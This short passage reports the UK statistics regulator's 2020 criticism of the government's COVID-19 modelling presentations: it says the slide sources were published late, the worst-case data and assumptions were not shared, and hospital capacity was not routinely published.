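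The statistics regulator criticised the government's lack of openness rather than its modelling. Its head, Humpherson (2020), warned in a letter to Vallance on 5 November of the "potential to confuse the public and undermine confidence in the statistics". The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* (2020) notes that the government published the sources for the slides three days late and had not shared the data and assumptions behind the worst-case scenario. England also did not routinely publish its hospital capacity, so nobody outside the government could properly check the projections of when beds would run out.
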